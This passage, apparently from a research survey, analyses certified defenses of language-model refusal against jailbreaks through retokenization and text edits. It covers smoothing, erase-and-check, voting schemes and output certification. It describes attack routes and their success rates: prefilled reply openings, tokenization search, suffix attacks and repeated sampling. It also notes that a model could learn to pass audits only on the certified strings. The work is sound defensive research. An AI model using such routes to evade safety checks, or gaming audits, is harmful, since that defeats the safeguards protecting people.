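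Suppose someone proved refusal at radius 2 for a real model. As an example, a 40-character request might have eight canonical tokens of five characters each. If the vocabulary is idealized to contain every substring, a token boundary can fall at any of 39 places, so the request has 2^39 tokenizations, or about 550 billion. The number with exactly m tokens is the number of ways to choose m − 1 boundaries from the 39 places.

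A tokenization within distance 2 has at most 10 tokens. About 293 million tokenizations are that short, which is 0.05% of the total. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for larger radii:

| Radius | Most tokens possible | Share of all tokenizations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 15 | 5.4% |
| 12 | 20 | 50% |

The true shares are much smaller, because most tokenizations with few tokens still share almost no tokens with the canonical one. If no piece of text repeats in the request, only 579 tokenizations lie within distance 2, about one in 950 million. Covering every tokenization takes a radius of 40, because splitting the request into single characters leaves no tokens in common with the canonical tokenization.

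In the idealized case, a tokenization drawn uniformly has 20.5 tokens on average, about 2.6 times the canonical number. Real vocabularies make short tokens even more common, because they include every byte but few long substrings. In Wolf and colleagues' training data, the token count increased 3.62-fold. At that rate, an eight-token request becomes about 29 tokens, so a radius below 21 wouldn't reach a typical draw. The random tokenizations that drew unsafe replies from OLMo 2 were at least that far from the canonical tokenization.

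A small radius could still be useful if the verifier applied it around many tokenizations instead of one, so that each forward pass certified a whole neighborhood. In the 40-character example, the largest neighborhood of radius 2 is around the tokenization into single characters and has 92,171 members. Covering all 550 billion tokenizations would take at least 6 million passes. At 1,000 passes per second, that minimum would take under two hours, compared with 17 years for trying every tokenization. For a request of 100 characters, the same calculation gives at least 10^23 passes.

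## Smoothing and sampling over tokenizations

None of the deterministic bounds so far covers every tokenization of a sentence-length request to a large transformer. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a different system, which runs the model on many random variants of each input and returns the majority answer. A verifier can certify this vote without looking inside the model. The earlier argument that queries alone can't certify refusal doesn't apply here, because it concerns the model's answer to each single tokenization, whereas the vote depends on an average over the random variants.

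The method comes from image classification, where the variants are copies of an image with random noise added. Two similar images produce similar collections of noisy copies, so their vote shares can't differ much. If the classifier labels 99% of one image's copies as a cat, it must also label most copies of any sufficiently similar image as a cat. Text has no direct equivalent of small numerical noise, so researchers had to find other ways to randomize it.

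### Random deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, smooth a classifier by deleting parts of its input. The system drops each token independently with probability p_del, and the classifier trains on texts thinned in the same way. Certification has four steps:

1. Draw a set of variants and find the majority answer.
2. Draw a second, separate set and count the votes for that answer.
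3. From the count, compute μ, a lower confidence bound on the answer's true vote share.
4. If μ is below the threshold ν, normally 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the answer and a certified radius.

The radius is in Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements:

r* = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ⌋

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability p_del^r, the system deletes all r of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every other variant votes against the certified answer, so the vote share under attack is at least μ − (1 − p_del^r). The formula gives the largest r that keeps this bound at or above ν. Insertions and deletions need a longer proof, based on the longest sequence of tokens that the two inputs share, but it gives the same radius.

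As an example, let the system delete 90% of tokens, and suppose the model refuses 3,960 of 4,000 variants of a request. The 95% lower bound on the vote share is about 0.987, so

log(1 + 0.5 − 0.987) / log 0.9 = 0.667 / 0.105 ≈ 6.3

and the certified radius is 6. A unanimous vote would give at most 6.6, which also rounds down to 6. Once the vote is nearly unanimous, only a higher deletion rate can increase the radius.

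RS-Del's tests show the same limit. They used a malware detector that reads programs as bytes and is 98.9% accurate without smoothing. The last column below gives the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
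| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The detector tolerates such heavy deletion because program files are long. A radius of 137 bytes is typically only about 0.06% of the file.

An operator who cares about one kind of error can lower the threshold for the answer that avoids it. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes this way, without losing accuracy. A chat service could similarly refuse a request whenever the model refuses at least 10% of its variants. With 90% deletion and a unanimous vote to refuse, this would raise the radius for refusal from 6 to 21, but the service would also refuse any harmless request for which the model refuses at least a tenth of the variants.

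### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others, because a long review can lose most of its words and still be clearly negative, while a short one can't. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate depend on the length |x|:

ψ(x) = max( p_lb, p·(1 − k/|x|) )

Here p_lb is the minimum deletion rate, p is the rate that very long texts approach, and k controls how quickly the rate rises. In the experiments p was 1, so a long text keeps about k words on average, whatever its length. With k = 23 and a minimum of 90%, a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% of its words. A 50-word review loses 90%, which leaves about five words.

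AdaptDel's deletion rate depends on the length of the text, which complicates the proof because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate. AdaptDel therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to a given radius, and increases the radius until some combination could change the answer. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best rate for each group.

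The table compares these methods with a fixed rate of 90%, using RoBERTa, a transformer for classifying text, as the base model. Each cell for a smoothed system gives its accuracy and its mean certified radius in words. (The paper's main results table lists IMDB and SpamAssassin under the wrong names, but its other results identify them.)

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
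|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, star ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB, movie reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The gains are large for spam and news and small for reviews. Each certificate used 5,000 runs of the classifier and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which is high for a safety claim. More runs would allow a lower limit on that chance.

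### What a radius in token edits covers

These certificates hold for every text within a few edits, but a new tokenization can replace every token. With the toy tokenizer, the canonical [p, enguin] and the non-canonical [peng, uin] have no token in common. Random deletion produces these variants:

```
from [p, enguin]:    [p, enguin]   [p]      [enguin]   [ ]
from [peng, uin]:    [peng, uin]   [peng]   [uin]      [ ]
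```

The only variant the two tokenizations share is the empty message. Deletion certificates count shared variants, so a certificate covering both tokenizations must depend entirely on how the model treats an empty message.

For the 40-character request from the previous section, which has eight canonical tokens, a deletion rate of 90% gives a radius of at most 6, so the certificate covers only tokenizations with up to 14 tokens. At most 2.7% of the request's tokenizations are that short, and most of those still differ from the canonical one by more than six edits. To cover the tokenization into 40 single characters, the system must delete at least 98.3% of tokens. It then deletes all eight canonical tokens in 87% of the variants, so the vote would come out the same for any other eight-token request, harmful or not.

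The AdaptDel experiments avoid this problem because they delete words instead of tokens. The system splits the text at spaces, drops some words, joins the rest and passes the result to the tokenizer, so the classifier never receives tokens that an attacker chose.

### Erase-and-check

A majority vote protects "harmful" and "safe" verdicts alike, although nobody gains by disguising a harmless request as a harmful one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry. Its method, erase-and-check, protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe before the chat model reads them. It defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, such as a nonsense suffix that makes the filter label it safe.

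Erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens in every way the attacker might have added them, and runs the filter on each shortened version as well as on the full prompt. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. When the attacker has added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so erase-and-check is certain to reject the attacked prompt if the filter flags the original. The share of unmodified harmful prompts that the filter catches is therefore a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check catches under such attacks. Llama 2 caught 92% of unmodified harmful prompts when used as the filter, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test.

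The number of versions depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If they all come at the end, there are d + 1 versions. If they can be scattered through the prompt, the procedure must try every subset of up to d tokens. A typical safe prompt in the tests had about 14 tokens, which gives 6,476 versions when d is 6. The table shows results for DistilBERT on safe prompts.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
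|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.6 seconds |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.1 seconds |

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm, since one flagged version is enough to reject a safe prompt. DistilBERT made few such errors because its training data included shortened safe prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as d grew. A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions. It caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in tests, but it offers no guarantee because it might skip the only version the filter would flag.

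A direct analogue of erase-and-check for tokenization would undo every change the attacker might have made to the tokens. Because the attacker may have cut the whole string differently, every member of T(x) is a possible starting point, and the procedure would have to check all of them, about 10^20 for a request of 100 characters. Erase-and-check has to search because nothing in an attacked prompt marks which tokens the attacker added. Undoing a retokenization doesn't require this search, because the tokenizer can recover the canonical version in one step.

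### Voting over fresh tokenizations

Smoothing can cover all of T(x) if the random variants are themselves tokenizations of the string. The following system is hypothetical, but its guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. When a caller sends tokens t, the system does this:

1. Decode t to the string x.
2. Draw N tokenizations of x from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one.
3. Run the model on each and record whether it refuses.
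4. Refuse if at least half of the runs end in refusal. Otherwise, generate a reply from the canonical tokenization.

The caller's tokens affect only step 1, and every t in T(x) decodes to the same x. For any model, each possible output therefore has the same probability for every t in T(x), which gives an invariance certificate with a distance of zero.

All tokenizations of a string have exactly the same set of alternatives, so a vote over random tokenizations is the same for each of them, and the certificate has no change to bound. SAFER, a 2020 method, instead replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote. Two synonyms usually have overlapping but different synonym lists, so swapping one for the other can change the vote, and the certificate has to bound that change. Text-CRS, from 2024, also covers reordered words and small shifts in the word vectors, though Huang and colleagues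 point out that it typically can't certify even a single edit in Levenshtein distance.

The proof holds only if neither the sampling nor the reply depends on the caller's tokenization t. If step 2 split some of the caller's tokens at random, the distribution would depend on t, because splitting [peng, uin], for example, can never produce [p, enguin]. A random seed computed from the received tokens would also break the proof, because a caller could try different tokenizations until the draw was favorable. In step 4, the reply must not be generated from the caller's tokens, because their tokenization would then influence the text.

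An invariant system can still comply with a harmful request. Let the failing share f be the probability that the model complies with the request when the tokenization is drawn from the distribution in step 2. If f is 22.8%, a vote of 25 complies about 0.14% of the time. If f is 60%, the vote complies 85% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Wolf and colleagues measured 22.8% as the average rate of unsafe replies for OLMo 2 under deep random tokenizations, but f can be much higher for individual requests.

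An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. At 0.14% per attempt, the chance of at least one compliant vote in 1,000 attempts is about 75%. Computing the seed from the decoded text and a secret key would prevent this, because the same text would then always get the same vote.

Voting is a poor choice for handling retokenization alone, because re-encoding gives the same invariance with one forward pass. If uniform draws are 3.62 times as long as canonical prompts, as in consistency training, a vote over 25 draws would process about 90 times as many prompt tokens as re-encoding. Voting would also protect OLMo 2 less well, since that model gave no unsafe replies to canonically tokenized requests.

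### The failing share and the worst case

Random testing puts an upper bound on the share of tokenizations that fail, f, but not on the worst case, as the first section noted. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − f)^n. With 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%, so if no draws fail, the 95% upper bound on f is about 0.3%. With five failures, the bound would be about 1.05%.

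For a request with 10^20 tokenizations and uniform draws, these bounds leave room for a great many failures:

| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on the failing share | Failures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 × 10^17 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 × 10^14 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 × 10^11 |

At 1,000 tokenizations per second, the last row would take about 12 days.

The confidence level applies to each request separately. A tester who computes a 95% bound for each of 200 requests should expect up to ten of the bounds to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 200, the tester needs to compute each bound at 99.975% confidence. With 1,000 draws per request, this raises each bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

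A bound on the share of tokenizations that make the model fail is useful when nobody chooses the tokenization. For example, a service may join separately encoded pieces of text, or a model may reread its own non-canonical output. If such accidents affect 0.2% of harmful requests and the model fails on at most 0.3% of the resulting tokenizations, they cause at most about six failures per million harmful requests. This estimate requires sampling from the tokenizations that the accidents produce. Joining two pieces changes a few tokens around one boundary, whereas a uniform draw usually changes tokens throughout the string, so testing on uniform draws could overstate or understate the risk.

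Although the bound is an average over tokenizations, it supports a guarantee against an attacker for the voting system, because that system discards the caller's tokenization and draws its own. If the system draws once from the distribution that the tester used, and at most 0.3% of that distribution fails, then the system's failure rate is at most 0.3%, whichever tokenization the caller sends. Taking the majority of three draws lowers the limit to about 0.003%.

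When a service passes the caller's tokens to the model unchanged, the bound gives almost no protection. If refusal fails on 0.3% of tokenizations, an attacker who samples them at random needs about 330 attempts on average. If it fails on one in a billion, random sampling takes too long, but a search guided by the model's probabilities may still find a failure because it moves toward the tokenizations where refusal is weakest.

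### Votes that also cover changes to the text

Smoothing is worth the extra model runs only if it also protects against attacks that re-encoding can't prevent, such as added nonsense or misspelled words. *SmoothLLM* (2023) applies smoothing to chat models. It randomly changes a share of the characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. Because it changes text, the tokenizer encodes every copy again and an attacker's tokenization has no effect.

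Its certificate assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more characters of its added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve is

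success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attacks survive however large k is.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that at most a share ε of attacks survives k or more changes. With ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In their example, an attacker adds 100 characters, bringing the prompt to 240, and the system changes 24 characters in each copy. Each copy then has about a 93% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote of ten copies easily exceeds the 95% target. This certificate is more realistic than the original, but ε is measured on known attacks. The analysis assumes that attackers don't optimize the added text to survive random changes, and an attacker who did could succeed much more often.

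Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each damaged copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. Their theorem says that a vote of N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

For 95% confidence, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies or 0.62 with 100. The theorem correctly describes how voting amplifies a majority, but α is the refusal rate on the attacked prompt, and the theorem doesn't bound that rate for untried attacks. To link α to the amount of damage, the paper assumes that α grows by at least L for each unit of damage and calls L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast α can change, so it can't guarantee any growth.

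Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate that holds for every attack of a given size. Their system keeps k of a request's n tokens and hides the rest from the model's attention. If an attacker changes r tokens, all of them are hidden with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. An attack can lower the share of votes for refusal by up to 1 − ρ and raise the share for compliance by the same amount. Refusal must therefore lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), as the paper's proof correctly derives. But the theorem and the certification program require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too small by exactly 1.

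The program can certify false claims. Suppose each variant of a 20-token request keeps 14 of the tokens, and a model refuses every variant unless it contains a certain trigger word. The model refuses all 100,000 variants of the original request, so the program certifies that the vote withstands five changed tokens. But if an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the variants contain it and the vote changes from refusal to compliance.

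The condition that the proof supports requires ρ to be above 1/2, even if the vote is unanimous. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii this condition allows. The last column gives accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
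| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The paper recommends keeping 70%, where the proof certifies nothing. The system may still be a good practical defense, since it cut the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests. In any case, the proof compares prompts of equal length position by position, so it wouldn't cover most retokenizations.

A sound alternative would be to decode the caller's tokens, create variants of the text by deleting words at random, and take a vote across them, using the certificates from RS-Del or AdaptDel. This would cover every tokenization of every text within r word edits of the request. But harmful requests are short, averaging 16 Llama tokens in a standard collection, according to Kumar and colleagues. With a fixed deletion rate and a majority vote, even r = 1 requires deleting at least half the words, and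 r = 6 requires deleting about 90%. At 90%, a 12-word request would keep about one word on average and disappear in 28% of the variants. The model would have to recognize the request from what was left without also refusing fragments of harmless questions.

Unlike retokenization, text edits can change the meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". Replacing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a system that certifies refusal at a radius of one word must refuse both.

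## What certified refusal says about safe outputs

Suppose a verifier proves that the refusal score of a harmful request stays above its threshold under every tokenization. The model computes this score before it writes anything, so the proof is evidence of a safe reply only to the extent that the score predicts the text. The proof also matters only if an attacker would send that exact string.

### From a refusal score to a reply

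In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful replies that Llama 3.2 3B might give to a question about making a bomb. One reply starts with "I can provide general information" and then names ingredients. The refusal score from the first section would count this reply as a refusal, because the score treats "I" as Llama 3's refusal opener.

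A verifier could use other scores, which differ in what they prove about the reply:

| Score computed from | What a certificate proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply token | The reply probably opens like a refusal | The rest of the reply complies |
| A probe inside the model | The activations look like those for a harmful prompt | Later layers ignore the signal |
| A separate classifier | The classifier flags the prompt | The chat model answers anyway |
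| A judge's verdict on the full reply | The judge would probably accept the reply | The judge is mistaken |

An internal probe has a practical advantage because the verifier only has to compute bounds up to the probe's layer. Stopping halfway through a 32-layer model could make the bounds much tighter, since their looseness can grow exponentially with depth. But the proof doesn't cover the layers after the probe, and Wolf and colleagues found that the probe's labels often don't match the model's behavior. After one version of consistency training, the probe still labeled 21% of harmful prompts as benign on worst-case tokenizations, but OLMo 2 gave unsafe replies to only 4.5% of requests.

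*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) computes formal guarantees for separate classifiers. It models the distribution of harmful prompts and calculates the share that a classifier provably flags. That share was 90% for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT to 100% and GPT-2 to 98%, presumably with more false alarms. A classifier protects a service only if the service blocks flagged prompts. Such a service can also re-encode its input, which deals with retokenization with less effort. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

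A judge's score of the whole reply comes closest to measuring what people mean by safety, but it is the hardest score to certify. The verifier would have to consider every reply the model might give, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10^163 sequences of 32 tokens.

Judges also make mistakes. Wolf and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They read 56 replies it had classified as unsafe and found that 39 were harmful, 9 were off topic, 7 were refusals and 1 was degenerate text. These replies came from an early version of the experiment, and only one person labeled them. If the same share of unsafe verdicts were correct in the final results, the 40.0% failure rate for OLMo 2 would be about 28%. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower rates in every comparison and reversed the order of two training methods.

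Llama Guard classified 73% of degenerate replies as unsafe, although they contain nothing harmful. Excluding such replies lowered the failure rate under search from 17.0% to 1.5% for one retrained version of Llama 3.2 3B.

### Sampling and repeated attempts

The failure rate also depends on how the service picks tokens. The 40.0% comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When Wolf and colleagues instead drew eight replies per request at temperature 1, which picks each token with the probability the model gives it, 45.8% of the replies were unsafe. The rate for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 32.0% to 39.4%, while the rate for Gemma 3 4B hardly changed, from 38.5% to 37.2%.

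When replies are sampled, an attacker who fails can try again. A threshold of 2 guarantees that refusal openers have a probability of at least about 88%, so up to 12% of replies could open some other way. Over ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one such reply could reach 72%. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a threshold of about 11.5, which is much harder to certify when the verifier's bounds are loose.

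When a model has more than one refusal opener, a positive refusal score doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will begin with one of them. The Qwen models have two openers. If these have probabilities of 26% and 25% and "Sure" has 49%, the score is slightly positive, but greedy decoding begins the reply with "Sure". For models with multiple openers, the verifier should therefore prove that one of them is the most probable token.

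### Safety training concentrated on the first few tokens

The opening of a reply carries a lot of information. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then gave the same instructions to base models, which have had no safety training, and wrote the first words of the reply for them. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time without a set opening, 14.4% when its reply had to start with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Models learn from ordinary text that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

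This makes it possible to estimate what a first-token certificate implies. Let p be the proven minimum probability of a refusal opener, and h the chance that a reply with such an opener turns out harmful anyway. Then

probability of harm ≤ 1 − p(1 − h).

With p = 0.88, the limit is about 14% if h = 0.021 and about 25% if h = 0.144. The proof establishes p, but h was only measured on canonical prompts, and an attacker might raise it by choosing a different tokenization.

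The same experiment points to a weakness in safety training. If a few words are enough to make a base model look safe, training can succeed by changing only those words. Qi and colleagues measured how far the predictions of chat models diverged from those of their base versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They suggest that this results from how developers train models. People who write example replies don't begin a reply with harmful instructions and then refuse, so models are seldom trained to stop partway. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized.

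An attacker who can write the start of the reply can skip the refusal. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Interfaces that let a caller choose the tokenization often let the caller write the assistant's turn as well. The refusal score describes the first reply token, which the attacker has already chosen in this case. To rely on a certificate, a service must accept token IDs only for the user's message and add the rest of the prompt itself.

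Even then, an attacker can put the beginning of a compliant reply inside the user's message. Wolf and colleagues found that, before consistency training, OLMo 2 gave 0% unsafe replies to this attack alone, but 86.0% when it was combined with a search over tokenizations. Consistency training on output probabilities lowered the second figure to 9.3%.

Newer training methods try to extend safety further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with its method and 3.3 with standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still represent harm deep into a reply, but that the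 signal is visible only at certain tokens. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, the activations there clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew with the length of the reply. A service could check that signal as the model writes.

A verifier could also certify a complete refusal, though none of the works cited here does so. It would start with the model's greedy reply to the canonical prompt, say a refusal of 50 tokens. For each position, it would prove that the refusal's next token is the most probable one under every tokenization of the request, given the refusal so far. Greedy decoding must then produce the same text for every member of T(x), so a person can read that text instead of relying on a judge. This takes 50 proofs instead of one, and it fails if the model words its refusal differently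 for some tokenizations, even when every version is safe.

### Requests that the certificate doesn't cover

A paraphrase, a translation or a version with one typo is a different string, so it lies outside T(x) and needs its own certificate. An attacker who replaces eight letters of a 50-letter request with other letters can produce about 8 × 10^19 different strings.

Many altered versions of a harmful string may work as attacks. With eight random character substitutions, 19.5% of the untrained OLMo 2's replies were unsafe. Placing requests inside a jailbreak prompt also changes the string. With that prompt, 12.0% of the same model's replies were unsafe, rising to 68.0% when a search also chose the tokenization.

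A model that has learned to ignore tokenization may handle some of these changes better. After consistency training, the rate with eight substitutions was 0% or 1.0%, depending on the version, although the training data contained no typing errors. Zheng and colleagues had suggested that models process unusual tokens as misspellings, which would explain the transfer. The transfer required harmful prompts in the training data, and a model trained only on benign prompts got worse, at 26.5%.

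Robustness to added text was much less consistent. The table shows the share of requests that got unsafe replies under two attacks on the text, again with greedy decoding. BEAST appends a 40-token suffix, and Charmer changes up to 20 characters chosen by search.

| Attack and model | Untrained | Trained to match outputs | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, OLMo 2 7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
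| BEAST, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| BEAST, Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Charmer, OLMo 2 7B | 50.0% | 41.6% | 46.7% |
| Charmer, Llama 3.2 3B | 48.0% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Charmer, Gemma 3 4B | 8.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |

Matching activations lowered the success of suffixes on all three models, but this version of the training also reduced the two smaller models' accuracy the most. Matching outputs made OLMo and Gemma considerably more vulnerable to suffixes than before. A developer could therefore retrain a model, obtain certificates for every tokenization of many requests, and still release it in a form that is easier to attack by other means.

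### Models that pass without being useful

A model that refuses everything satisfies the certification claim for every string, and this is easy to verify because a constant score has tight bounds. Training can come close to producing such a model by accident. The model that Wolf and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone refused 61.4% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A program at the other extreme decodes the caller's tokens and refuses if the text equals x. It is certain to refuse every tokenization of x, but it answers the same request with a comma added. A language model could learn similar behavior if its developer knew in advance which strings an auditor would certify. The auditor should therefore choose the strings after training and test paraphrases of each one.

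A certificate means little without the refusal rate on safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues report both for erase-and-check, which accepts 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. Wolf and colleagues looked for set phrases near the start of the reply. On misspelled prompts, this method missed between 7.0% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model, and it missed the most where the reported refusal rate was lowest.

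The same verifier could also check that a model doesn't refuse safe prompts. For a safe prompt, it would compute an upper bound on the refusal score and try to prove that the score stays below the threshold under every tokenization. A model that refuses everything would fail this test, and so would a verifier whose bounds are too loose to distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones.

### What an invariance certificate adds

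So far a certificate appears to prove a narrow claim about an imperfect score on one string. An invariance certificate establishes much more, because it extends the result of every test on ordinary text to all tokenizations of that text. The developer can run these tests with any judge and for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody had thought of when the verifier ran.

Let P_c be the distribution of the model's complete replies to the canonical prompt, and P_t the distribution for another tokenization t. Let B be any set of replies, such as all those that a judge would call harmful. By the definition of total variation (TV),

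P_t(B) ≤ P_c(B) + TV(P_t, P_c).

If tests show that canonical prompts lead to harm at most 0.1% of the time, and a verifier proves that the total variation is at most 0.02 for every tokenization, then none of them leads to harm more than 2.1% of the time.

A verifier will normally bound the model's predictions one token at a time, however, and small differences add up over a reply. Suppose it proves that the next-token distributions differ by at most δ in total variation, whatever the reply so far. The limit for a complete reply follows in three steps:

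1. Generate two replies together, one from P_c and one from P_t. While they are identical, it is possible to draw their next tokens jointly so that the tokens differ with probability at most δ.
2. After n tokens, the replies are still identical with probability at least (1 − δ)^n.
3. A set of replies can be more probable under t only because of cases in which the two replies differ. Therefore TV(P_t, P_c) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

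With δ = 0.001 and replies of 500 tokens, the limit is about 0.39. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out that a model that is harmless on canonical prompts causes harm 39% of the time under some other tokenization. The formula can't be improved without more information, because the total does reach 39% if the canonical prompt always leads to the same reply and another tokenization gives a 0.1% chance of a harmful token at each step.

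A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence works much better over long replies. The divergence between two distributions of complete replies is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a limit of κ nats per token allows at most nκ nats over a reply of n tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to √(nκ/2), which grows with the square root of the length. The table compares two per-token limits that both guarantee a total variation of at most 0.001 for a single token.

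| Length of reply | Total variation of 0.001 per token | Divergence of 0.000002 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 100 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 500 tokens | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second limit is harder to prove because it rules out the example with the harmful token. It is also far below what training achieves. After consistency training, Llama 3.2 3B averages about 0.006 nats, which is 3,000 times the limit. Even if that average were a proven maximum, it would give no useful guarantee for a 500-token reply.

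Refusals are often short, and the two replies in the argument have to agree only until the canonical one ends, so the guarantee weakens little when a model refuses in 20 tokens. The verifier must still allow for many possible replies. It could sample replies to the canonical prompt, prove a limit over all tokenizations at each position in each reply, add up the limits for each reply, and average the totals. The resulting certificate would be probabilistic because the replies are sampled, but it would still cover every member of T(x).

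An additive limit protects poorly against rare disasters. If harm has a probability of one in a million under the canonical prompt, a total variation of 0.02 allows it to become about 20,000 times as likely. Limiting the ratio between two probabilities avoids this, and a method that directly certifies outputs uses such a ratio.

### Limits on forbidden replies

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, start from the output instead of the prompt. Their method, VALID, is for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for medical questions. Besides the main model L, it uses a small guide model G that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The service works like this:

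1. L writes a reply y to the prompt.
2. The service computes the probability of y under L, given the prompt, and under G, which never sees the prompt.
3. If L's probability is at most 2^(kN) times G's, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting, the service returns y.
4. Otherwise it tries again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The service can return y only if L's probability for y is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and it has T chances to do so. For every possible prompt, the probability of y is therefore at most

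2^(kN) · T · G(y).

With k = 5, one attempt and a 20-token reply, the limit is 2^−60, or about 10^−18, if the guide model gives each token a probability of about 2^−8, as it might for text on an unfamiliar subject. If the reply is on the permitted subject and each token has a probability of 2^−4, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no restriction.

The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds for every tokenization, typing error, paraphrase, translation and jailbreak. In this respect the guarantee is much broader than any certificate over T(x), and it doesn't require a verifier to search a tokenization graph.

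Emde and colleagues tested a medical service with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide model of 184 million parameters. When they capped the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set at 10^−5, the service wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a cap of 10^−10, the score fell to 47.7%.

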